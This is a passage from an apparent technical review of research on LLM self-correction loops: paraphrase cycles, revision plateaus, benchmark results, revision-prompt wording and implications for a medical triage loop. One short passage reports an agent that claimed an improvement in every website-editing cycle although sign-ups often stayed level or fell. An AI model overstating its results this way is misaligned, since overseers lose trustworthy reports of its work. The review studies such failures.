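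Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had four models rephrase sentences 50 times, giving them only the latest version each time. When a model always chose the most likely next word, it usually settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences within a few rounds. For example, Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and then back. Random word choice delayed these returns and produced a larger number of distinct sentences. Switching between prompts or models also added variety, but some sentences still came back.

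Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found looser cycles over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, with each new version resembling the one from two rounds earlier. They scored this resemblance as 1 minus the average distance between such pairs. The scores for English sentences included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.81 for GPT-4o. A text that never changed would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't establish a cycle, but charts of the distances between all the rounds showed that odd and even versions formed separate groups. The pattern persisted when the researchers alternated between four models or chose at random from four prompts.

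Wang and colleagues connect the cycles to tasks that can be reversed. If sentence B paraphrases sentence A, then A also paraphrases B. They found similar patterns when models repeatedly polished, clarified or formalised paragraphs. Translation back and forth had the highest score, 0.87, but that task by design returns to the original language every second round.

Repeated refinement can instead lead to a round in which the model changes nothing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each, with extended reasoning off. At temperature zero, every abstract reached a round with no changes, after an average of 2.6 rounds. At the default temperature, 94% did, after an average of 4.66 rounds.

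The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues told the model to make only genuine improvements and to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal. A model asked to paraphrase is supposed to change the sentence every time, so the shortest possible cycle has two steps. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

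Stopping after a round without changes doesn't guarantee that the text has settled, either. Even at temperature zero, 8% of the abstracts changed in the last round, although all of them had already gone through a round without changes. At the default temperature, 44% changed in the last round.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested models that had to make a change. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to modify a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. They did 150 runs, one for each combination of 50 versions of the instruction and three starting programs. In 87% of the runs, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, so most changes only replaced details such as "left" with "right". A conventional method that replaced parts of the program at random produced about 143 structures per run.

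The prompt's wording had a large effect. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures over 300 steps, while a request for "exploratory modifications" led to 140. Models also varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4 producing as few as six different programs in a run and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning producing up to 301, counting the starting program. The two models that ran both with and without reasoning produced more variety with it. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

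The models in this experiment saw only the current program, so their returns to earlier programs are evidence that they strongly prefer some changes over others, not that they were disobedient.

### From texts to decisions

The argument about fixed rules applies to decisions as well as texts. If the scale is short and the loop carries forward only the latest grade, an analyst can map the whole rule. With five grades, the analyst can start the same case from each grade, run one round 20 times, and record the resulting grade each time. These 100 runs would show whether the case has a grade that leads back to itself (a fixed point) or two grades that lead to each other. If 3 leads to 2 in 90% of runs and 2 leads to 3 in 90%, a loop that starts at 3 has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of alternating for four rounds.

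Permission to leave an answer unchanged probably matters here too. If the prompt requires a change every round, the model can't keep even a correct grade.

GPT-5.5's average of 2.6 rounds comes from editing well-written abstracts, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for grading patients. The text experiments also had no separate critique step. In a self-reflection loop, each round can add a new objection, which may change an answer that would otherwise have settled.

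Returning to an exact sentence is also much stronger evidence of a preference than returning to one of five grades, because a sentence can be phrased in far more than five ways. In Geng and colleagues' tests, individual sentences often recurred within 50 rounds, but whole paragraphs rarely did. Shorter outputs recur more easily, and a grade is even shorter than a sentence.

The amount of text a model changes can also be a misleading measure of how much its decision changed. A model can rewrite its entire explanation and keep the same grade, or change a single digit and send a patient to a different queue, so the analyst should track the decision separately from the wording.

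### Rounds that add little

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) measured how much answers changed when three small models from 2024 revised them ten times. The 144 revision sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact. Otherwise, the prompt told it to improve or correct its answer without adding new information.

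In the sequences without an outside check, the average share of the text that changed per round fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. The fall ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly.

The change per round rose 28%, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 after the outside check. DeVilling interprets this as evidence that outside information restores progress, but a new fact in the prompt will usually cause some rewriting whether or not the answer improves. The instruction not to add information may also explain why later changes were small in the other sequences.

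The experiment is small, with 24 sequences per model in each condition, and has a single independent author. Only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without a check met the paper's main definition of a plateau, so the results don't support the idea that every loop plateaus. A falling rate of change could equally mean that a model has found a good answer, is stuck on a bad one, or has drifted to its usual wording.

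In longer loops, a model can keep making changes without improving the result. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) edit a website to increase sign-ups. A program simulated the visitors and counted how many signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

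When the loop relied on the agent's assessment of changes, it kept all of them, and later changes lowered the result to 19% below its best. A stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts also judged poorly. 44% of the changes it accepted had reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

The judge had no access to the number of sign-ups. On a second task, where it could check success from the files, it stopped accepting changes that brought no improvement. Park and Choi describe their work as a preliminary pilot, and their simulated visitors responded to only a few features of the page, such as its length and the number of steps needed to sign up. A triage loop is closer to their first task because the best evidence of whether a grade was right often comes only after a doctor has examined the patient, although the model can check the grade against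 the nurse's note before then.

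## When self-correction helps and when it does harm

A loop can record an improvement in every cycle while its results get worse, as Park and Choi found with their website agent. Anyone planning a loop should therefore check whether having the model review its own answers helps at all before choosing guardrails. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2023, partly because small choices in prompting and scoring can turn a gain into a loss.

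### The dispute over the early results

Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop in two versions, each with up to two rounds of critique and revision. In the first, they used the answer key to end the loop as soon as an answer was right. In the second, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Loop with answer key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
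|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

CommonSenseQA has everyday questions with five options, and HotpotQA has trivia questions that require several facts. Chance could explain most of the largest gain in the table, GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA. The model got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first, which left four options for each. Guessing among these at random, without repeats, would find the right answer within two tries half the time and raise accuracy to 87.9%.

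Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer can lead it to choose another option. GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic fell less, by 13 of 200 questions.

Huang and colleagues also found that a self-correction loop can seem to improve answers when it is only making up for a poor first prompt. On a writing task with required content, *Self-Refine* had reported a rise from 44% to 67%, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and adding the loop lowered the score to 75.1%.

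In 2024, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* attributed the losses to prompts that hinted at an error and to random word choice. With neutral prompts and a temperature of zero, its four main models gained an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points. With the biased prompts, GPT-4 lost 8.6 points. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because two models that Huang and colleagues tested at a temperature of zero also lost accuracy. After two rounds, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

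The 2024 reply also reports that GPT-3.5 scored 75.92% on CommonSenseQA when it reasoned before its first answer, and exactly the same when it answered immediately and reasoned only in the second pass. The small gains from self-correction may just come from reasoning that the model skipped the first time.

*When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) found that the effect of self-correction also depends on the task. Li, Yang and Ettinger had GPT-3.5 write four independent answers to each question, criticise each one, and then produce a final answer from all the answers and critiques. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, a score for similarity to reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2% in a sample of 1,000 answers that they checked by hand.

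In a control run, the model received the four answers without the critiques and scored 60.7 on TruthfulQA and 80.8% on HotpotQA. The critiques therefore helped on one test and lowered the score on the other.

### Larger tests

Zhang tested one round of intrinsic self-correction on 29 open-weight models with up to 123 billion parameters, using BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. In Corr2Cause, models judge whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Zhang did not run every model on every benchmark, which left 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell in 39, rose in 38 and stayed the same in 5. The medians below come from Zhang's full list of results.

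| Test | Fell | Rose | Unchanged | Median change | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 | 8 | 0 | −0.6 points | −60.9 to +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 16 | 2 | +0.1 points | −12.1 to +25.6 |
| Corr2Cause | 9 | 14 | 3 | +0.1 points | −41.2 to +27.6 |

A round of self-correction changed accuracy by less than one point in 45 of the 82 combinations, but a few models had very large gains or losses.

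Some of these extreme results probably have little to do with reasoning. Devstral 2, the largest model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on yes/no questions. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model may have reversed many answers or failed to give them in a readable form.

The biggest gain on Corr2Cause is also suspect. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 56.1% to 83.7%, but three different models had first-answer scores of exactly 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question. The revision prompt included an instruction to correct any answer that the premise didn't justify, which favours "no", so Qwen3-Coder may simply have moved towards the more common answer.

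Many of the arithmetic scores for first answers were surprisingly low. Zhang recorded 40.9% for Qwen2.5-72B on GSM8K, while Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured 95.1% for the same model and test. The difference probably comes from output limits, prompts or answer extraction. Zhang's figures are still useful for comparing two passes under one procedure, but they are a poor guide to how a round of self-correction would affect a model that had enough space to work through the problem in its first answer.

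*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, tests 11 correction methods on seven datasets, with about 100 questions from each. Averaged over several models, *Self-Refine* raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

The GPQA gain probably overstates how much self-correction helps. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, well above what the models scored on their first answers. Something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the starting score. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer reached 92.0%, slightly more than *Self-Refine*. Models trained to reason at length also gained little from the extra methods, given the added time.

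Medical questions are closer to the triage example. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reason through multiple-choice questions and then review their reasoning. Each model repeated the review until it reported no errors or had done ten reviews.

| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
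| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

After reflection, GPT-4o answered two fewer questions correctly on HeadQA and about 13 more on MedQA. On each test, it approved more than 85% of its first answers without revising them, which limited both harm and benefit. More reviews didn't steadily improve accuracy, and the smaller model's accuracy on MedQA went up and down. Both models are old, but these results don't suggest that reflection alone would make a medical decision much more reliable.

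### Low starting accuracy and the accuracy-correction paradox

A model with many wrong answers has more to gain from revision and less to lose, as the break-even formula implies. Li and colleagues looked for this effect in individual HotpotQA questions, which they grouped by how many of the model's independent answers were correct, adding wrong answers artificially to fill the gaps. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the answers were correct on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones.

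Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because accuracy can't fall on a question the model always gets wrong. Without an answer key, nobody knows the share of correct answers, so Li and colleagues suggest using agreement among fresh answers instead. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, reflection probably won't help. If its answers vary, reflection may be worth trying, especially on a hard question. This rule can't detect when a model is consistently wrong.

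However, models with room to improve don't always do so. In Zhang's arithmetic results, nine of the 16 models that started below 41% lost accuracy, and only one gained more than a point. Of the 12 models that started above 45%, 11 gained. The six that gained most were all trained to reason at length and may have made better use of the second pass.

The accuracy-correction paradox is the claim that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) bases this claim on tests of three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li asked each model to revise only the solutions it had got wrong.

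| Model | Accuracy at first | Errors | Errors the model recognised | Errors corrected in one revision (95% interval) | Errors corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% (6–35%) | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% (22–37%) | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% (20–34%) | 68% |

Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. A model can fix a slip by redoing the calculation, but it has to approach the problem differently to fix a misreading. The explanation is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, and Li didn't check the labels against human ones.

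The evidence for the paradox itself is weak. DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. Some of Zhang's results also show the opposite pattern. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model started at 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K and corrected 48% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% and corrected 35%.

Li's results don't show which models should revise their answers, because the correct solutions never went through revision. At the one-round correction rates in the table, revision would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as long as it made fewer than 13.6% of the model's correct answers wrong. For DeepSeek, the limit would have been 1.1%.

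### Finding an error and knowing where it is

Self-correction should work best when an error is easier to detect than to avoid. Li's recognition rates don't properly test this, because every solution in that test was wrong. A model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect an ability to detect errors or a tendency to call any solution wrong. A useful test would also include correct solutions and count the false alarms.

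Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it must have fixed some by solving the problem again without first identifying a mistake. The three-round results fit this explanation. If each attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, three attempts would fix 64% of errors, close to the 61% Li reports. For GPT-3.5, the same calculation gives 61%, compared with a reported 68%.

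Models also seem to notice errors more readily in text that isn't their own. On arithmetic problems in *Self-Correction Bench*, models used 179.5% more words that signal a correction, such as "wait", when errors were presented as coming from outside than when they appeared in the model's own output. Presenting an answer to the critic as someone else's work may therefore help. But Gemma also changed its correct answers more readily when Kumaran and colleagues credited them to another model, so a test of this method has to count changes from correct to wrong answers as well.

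Self-correction could be easier when a model knows where the error is. Zhang cites a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, whose title is its main result. Li also tested location hints, but had the models write them. With these hints, the share of errors corrected fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude. DeepSeek corrected 8 of 30 errors, up from 5, although Li writes in the summary that hints hurt every model.

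Both results can be true if the hints pointed to the wrong step. In triage, a nurse who points out an overlooked drug gives the model reliable information about where to look. But if a critique requires the model to guess which part of its reasoning failed, the model may defend or rewrite the wrong part.

### Outside feedback and answers that are easy to check

CorrectBench includes a direct comparison of the same method with and without outside tools. These are the average changes in accuracy for *Reflexion*:

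| Dataset | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −11.2 | +7.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | −16.1 | +2.3 |
| GPQA | +0.7 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K | −18.8 | +3.4 |
| AQUA (algebra) | −12.9 | +7.0 |
| MATH | −10.1 | +6.2 |

The difference is large, but Tie and colleagues note that *Reflexion* was designed to use tools. Some of the losses may come from running an incomplete system. Outside information also has to suit the task. CRITIC, which also uses tools, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9 points.

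Some answers are easy to check without any tool. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Finding such an assignment can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. They compared SAT with several other tasks, including multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where a wrong answer may look reasonable.

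The harm rate (h) and recovery rate (r) below come from their counts of answers that changed between right and wrong.

| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT h / r | Exam accuracy | Exam h / r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% / 50% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% / 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 1% / 58% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% / 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% / 74% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% / 12% |
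| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 1% / 68% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% / 17% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% / 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% / 16% |

Gemini Pro refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam. On SAT, the models corrected at least half their errors and rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The more accurate models also tended to correct a larger share of their errors, the opposite of the accuracy-correction paradox.

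On the exam, every model's accuracy rose slightly, but most models changed more than half of their correct answers. If the second answers had been guesses unrelated to the first, h and r would add up to about 100%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 they add up to 89%, so a small rise in accuracy is not evidence that the model found its mistakes.

The SAT gains may be partly due to the prompts. The first prompt asked for a valid assignment, while the second told the model to check the clauses one by one. Huang and colleagues had criticised this kind of mismatch. A fairer comparison would put the checking instruction in the first prompt too.

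Stav and colleagues also looked at 23 kinds of problem in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They had two other models score how easy the answers were to verify. Higher scores went with larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match), while initial accuracy had almost no relation to the gains (0.05). There were exceptions, including the largest gain, 16.2 points, which came on logic puzzles that scored below average for verifiability. The largest loss, 4.3 points, came on film recommendations, which were among the hardest answers to verify.

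Triage falls between these cases. A model can check whether it copied the blood pressure correctly or missed a drug on the list, but it can't check in the same way whether a patient with unclear symptoms should get a triage grade of 2 or 3. The evidence is better for a self-correction loop limited to the first kind of check than for one that reconsiders the whole grade.

### Spending the same calls on independent answers

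Even a loop that improves accuracy may be a poor use of computation. If critique and revision are separate calls, a four-round loop makes nine calls, one for the first answer and two for each round. The same nine calls could instead generate nine independent answers for a majority vote.

Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested multi-agent debate on GSM8K with GPT-3.5. Three copies of the model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own.

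| Method | Answers per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Vote | 9 | 88.2% |

The second round of debate added three answers without raising accuracy, while the vote's accuracy kept improving. A self-reflection loop, where the model sees only its own answers, did even worse in the main test. Two rounds took five calls and lowered accuracy on the same problems from 75.9% to 74.7%. That test used a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable.

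Newer comparisons disagree, with Gu and colleagues favouring independent attempts and *The Sequential Edge* favouring revision.

Voting reduces random errors but strengthens a consistent mistake, such as always overlooking the same drug. If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 70% of the time, a majority vote among three sampled answers is right 78% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35% of the time. A critique could in principle catch a consistent mistake, although the model may overlook the drug again.

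For a triage system, the practical test is to compare three results on cases with known grades: a single answer, a vote among nine answers, and the last answer of a four-round self-correction loop. The first answer should include reasoning in all three, so that the loop doesn't look better merely because it corrects a first answer given without reasoning. The comparison should record tokens as well as calls, because the loop's prompts grow longer each round.

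### Checking within a single response

Models that reason at length already check their work before answering, so a separate round of self-correction may have less to fix. Silver and colleagues tested this ability by planting errors. Each of seven models began solving a problem, and another model altered the first 100 tokens, for example by changing a multiplication to a division. The original model then continued from the altered text as if it had written the error itself.

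On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.4% of the problems without the planted error and 89.3% with it. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%. Some models without special reasoning training could therefore correct themselves midway, but they missed many simple errors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. Every attempt contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often models needlessly change correct work.

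In ordinary reasoning, most checks confirm what the model has already written. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the reasoning steps of four open-weight models on competition mathematics. About a third of the steps, and sometimes more, reflected on earlier work. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, while most of the others reconsidered the approach. Of the rechecks, 85% to 95% found no error.

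The four models didn't reflect more when problems were harder. They all reflected most on MATH500, one of the easier test sets, where rechecking was also especially common.

Rechecking can be useful even when most checks only confirm the answer. If one recheck in ten finds an error, a response with ten rechecks contains one correction on average, and that correction may make the final answer right. Long and colleagues therefore tried to remove only the checks unlikely to find an error. Their program compared each new check with a store of past ones and told the model to move on if similar checks had rarely found errors. This cut token use by up to 20.3% while keeping accuracy about the same.

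This result agrees with the experiment by Liu, Shen and colleagues that blocked the word "Wait". Neither study tested a separate round of reflection, but both suggest that another general request to double-check will mostly make a reasoning model repeat work it has already done.

### The newest models

Evidence on frontier models is limited. Zhang tested no commercial models, and the medical study used only GPT-4o and its smaller version. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model in the revision tests above, gained 3 points on SAT and 1 to 1.4 points on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Those gains are encouraging for tasks with checkable answers, but newer models have since replaced this one.

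*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested mid-2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but on a different question. Six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages of their writers. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. After learning the correct ages, one model mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, although it had the lowest accuracy of the six. A model's fluent explanation of an error is therefore weak evidence that it could have caught the error. The experiment used only three texts, so it can't establish how common the problem is, and the models had no chance to revise their answers.

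None of the studies in this section measured harm and recovery rates for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so anyone running one of these models in a loop will have to measure those rates on the task itself. For a model that is already about 95% accurate, a harm rate of 1% or 2% can cancel the gains. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence requires about 300 correct first answers, none of which the model changes to a wrong one.

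## Constraints written into the revision instruction

Small differences in the wording of a revision instruction can change how many correct answers the model changes to wrong ones. The instruction can hint that the answer is wrong, restrict the options, tell the model what to criticise or limit how much the answer may change, but all of these can backfire.

### Asking for a check or for a change

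Zhang tested five revision instructions with 11 open-weight models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Each model revised the same first answers under every instruction, so differences in the first answers couldn't explain the results.

| Instruction | What it told the model |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Double-check the answer, and change it only if the passage clearly contradicts it |
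| Stay | Keep the answer unless there is a direct contradiction |
| Hard stay | The same, in stronger terms |
| Switch | Move away from the answer if the earlier reasoning has any plausible weakness |
| Hard switch | The same, in stronger terms |

All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. More forceful requests to switch added more changes from right answers to wrong ones than from wrong to right. The condition in the switch instructions is probably too easy to meet, since a model can find a "plausible weakness" in almost any reasoning.

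The losses under the two stay instructions are more surprising, because keeping every first answer would have caused no loss. The models must have overturned some correct answers anyway, or replied in a form that the program couldn't read. Zhang gives no margins of error for this comparison, so the ranking of the milder instructions is uncertain. But even the best of the five instructions did worse on average than leaving the first answers alone.

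Zhang also measured the probability that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to the correct answer before and after revision, and found that it fell on many questions. A model that keeps a correct answer in one round may therefore be more likely to change it in the next, although Zhang ran only one round.

### Restricting the options

A fixed list of options leaves a model less room to wander than free text does. To measure the difference, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in both formats. One set asked whom a pronoun referred to, and the other tested common misconceptions. The models then reviewed their earlier responses for five rounds. These are the average accuracies of the six models under the simplest prompt:

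| Questions and format | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free text | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 37.5% | 38.2% |
| Misconceptions, free text | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

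The models changed their answers often in free text and much less in multiple choice. Rahmani and colleagues found that many early changes in free text were helpful but that harmful ones became more common in later rounds. In multiple choice, the models kept most of their correct answers but rarely corrected a wrong first choice.

The averages don't quite fit that account, because multiple choice gained more than free text on both sets of questions. Some wrong choices must have been corrected. The differences are small, though, and each set had only about 100 questions.

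Two published logs from Llama-3.1-8B show that a steady answer can be misleading. Asked which church all Mexicans belong to, the model chose B, then D four times, and finally A, the correct option, which stated that there is no such church. On a pronoun question where A was also correct, it chose C and then D five times. After four rounds both logs showed a run of Ds, and a reader could not have told from the letters which one would reach the correct answer.

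A triage loop that asks for a grade from 1 to 5 already restricts the answer to a short list of options. These results suggest that a grade will change less often than a free-text description of urgency, but a wrong grade may also persist. Five of the six models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may behave differently.

### Telling the model what to look for

An instruction can describe the faults that matter instead of asking for general criticism. Dewri tested this with four models in *GIER*. For questions about privacy policies, for example, one description covered missing information and another covered off-topic sentences.

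The model received these descriptions with the first prompt. In each round, it scored its latest answer from 0 to 10 for each fault, explained the scores, wrote a plan and revised the answer if necessary. Dewri ran five rounds on 100 examples per task.

The method improved explanations. When GPT-4.1 judged scientific claims, its explanations quoted 63% of the reference sets of evidence without the descriptions, 74% with the descriptions in the first prompt, and 85% after revision. Half of the gain therefore came before revision.

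The decisions themselves mostly got no better. The table compares accuracy before and after revision, with the descriptions in the prompt both times:

| Model | Scientific claims | Privacy questions | Everyday inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92% → 92% | 70% → 63% | 57% → 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87% → 87% | 61% → 59% | 60% → 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 65% → 64% | 56% → 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% → 91% | 61% → 53% | 54% → 61% |

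Accuracy fell in seven of the 12 combinations and rose in two. Dewri describes it as stable because the changes weren't statistically significant, but a test on 100 examples can easily miss a loss of several points.

After revision, GPT-4.1 treated more of the privacy questions as answerable. It recognised 46 of the 50 that had an answer in the policy, up from 41, but it also treated 33 of the 50 unanswerable ones as answerable, up from 21. The criterion about missing information may have pushed decisions in this direction, since a model that declares a question unanswerable supplies no information. When Dewri removed that criterion, the model sometimes made more accurate decisions.

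A model told to check only whether its triage grade overlooks a danger could drift in the same way, towards urgency. Telling it to check for exaggerated danger too might balance this, though Dewri didn't test paired criteria of this kind.

Dewri also warns of "hallucinated compliance", in which a model writes a plausible but wrong explanation that seems to meet the criteria. Stating a criterion doesn't guarantee that the revision will meet it. One criterion for the scientific claims required explanations grounded in the source text, but the share of each explanation that matched the source fell for three of the four models, from 49% to 38% for Llama 3.3 70B. Dewri suggests that these models tended to paraphrase.

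### Asking for a fixed number of flaws

A critique step is pointless if the model approves everything. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having the model write a plan for a software project, name exactly three flaws in it (inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements), and then correct all three. The fixed number rules out an empty critique and makes it easy to check that the model followed the instruction.

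The same model, GPT-5, judged the revised plan better than the first draft in 10 out of 10 runs. An earlier version of the method, which had no critique and generated new plans until two in a row were similar, won 75 of 100 comparisons. Ten wins in ten runs are compatible with a true win rate as low as about 70%, so the results don't establish that the version with the critique worked better.

Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that all ten runs used the same prompt and that the judge may have favoured longer or more polished text. They also warn that the model may list three matters of style instead of three real faults.

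A plan for a whole software project probably contains three flaws, but a single grade may contain none. Suppose a model grades 100 patients and gets 80 right. If it must list three flaws for each grade, it will list 300. If each wrong grade rests on one mistake, at most 20 of those listed flaws are real reasons to change a grade. The other objections, at least 280 of them, could lead the model to change grades erratically.

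The instruction "List any errors, or write that there are none" sets no quota of errors, but it brings back the risk that the model will approve its answer automatically. Freeman and colleagues didn't compare this instruction with the version that sets a quota.

### Changing the instruction from round to round

A loop can also choose its next instruction based on the last round. *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu and colleagues' method, does this to address three problems. In redundant iterations, the model keeps rechecking a correct answer. In drifting iterations, as the paper defines them, it moves between right and wrong answers. In stubborn iterations, it never reaches the right answer, whether it repeats one error or switches between different ones.

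The method works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 writes a short hint about how to approach the question. For "Can a honey bee sting a human more than once?", the hint is about what happens to the bee's stinger.
2. The main model answers the question and then revises its answer.
3. A simple program compares the two answers.
4. If they differ, GPT-3.5 selects the better one, which becomes the starting point for the next round.
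5. If they match and GPT-3.5 finds them reasonable, the loop stops. If they match but it finds them wrong, the main model writes a fresh answer, and the loop compares that with the old one.

The loop runs for at most four rounds. On GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, it gave these results:

| Model | One answer | One answer with a hint | Vote among eight | Always accept the revision | Full method |
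|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3% | 84.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.5% | 17.0% | 22.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.6% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

The choice between the old and new answers mattered most for accuracy. When Liu and colleagues removed it and always accepted the revision, accuracy fell by an average of 4.4 points across all their tests. Removing the hints lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Removing the comparison of answers barely affected accuracy, but the loop then always ran for four rounds instead of an average of 2.2.

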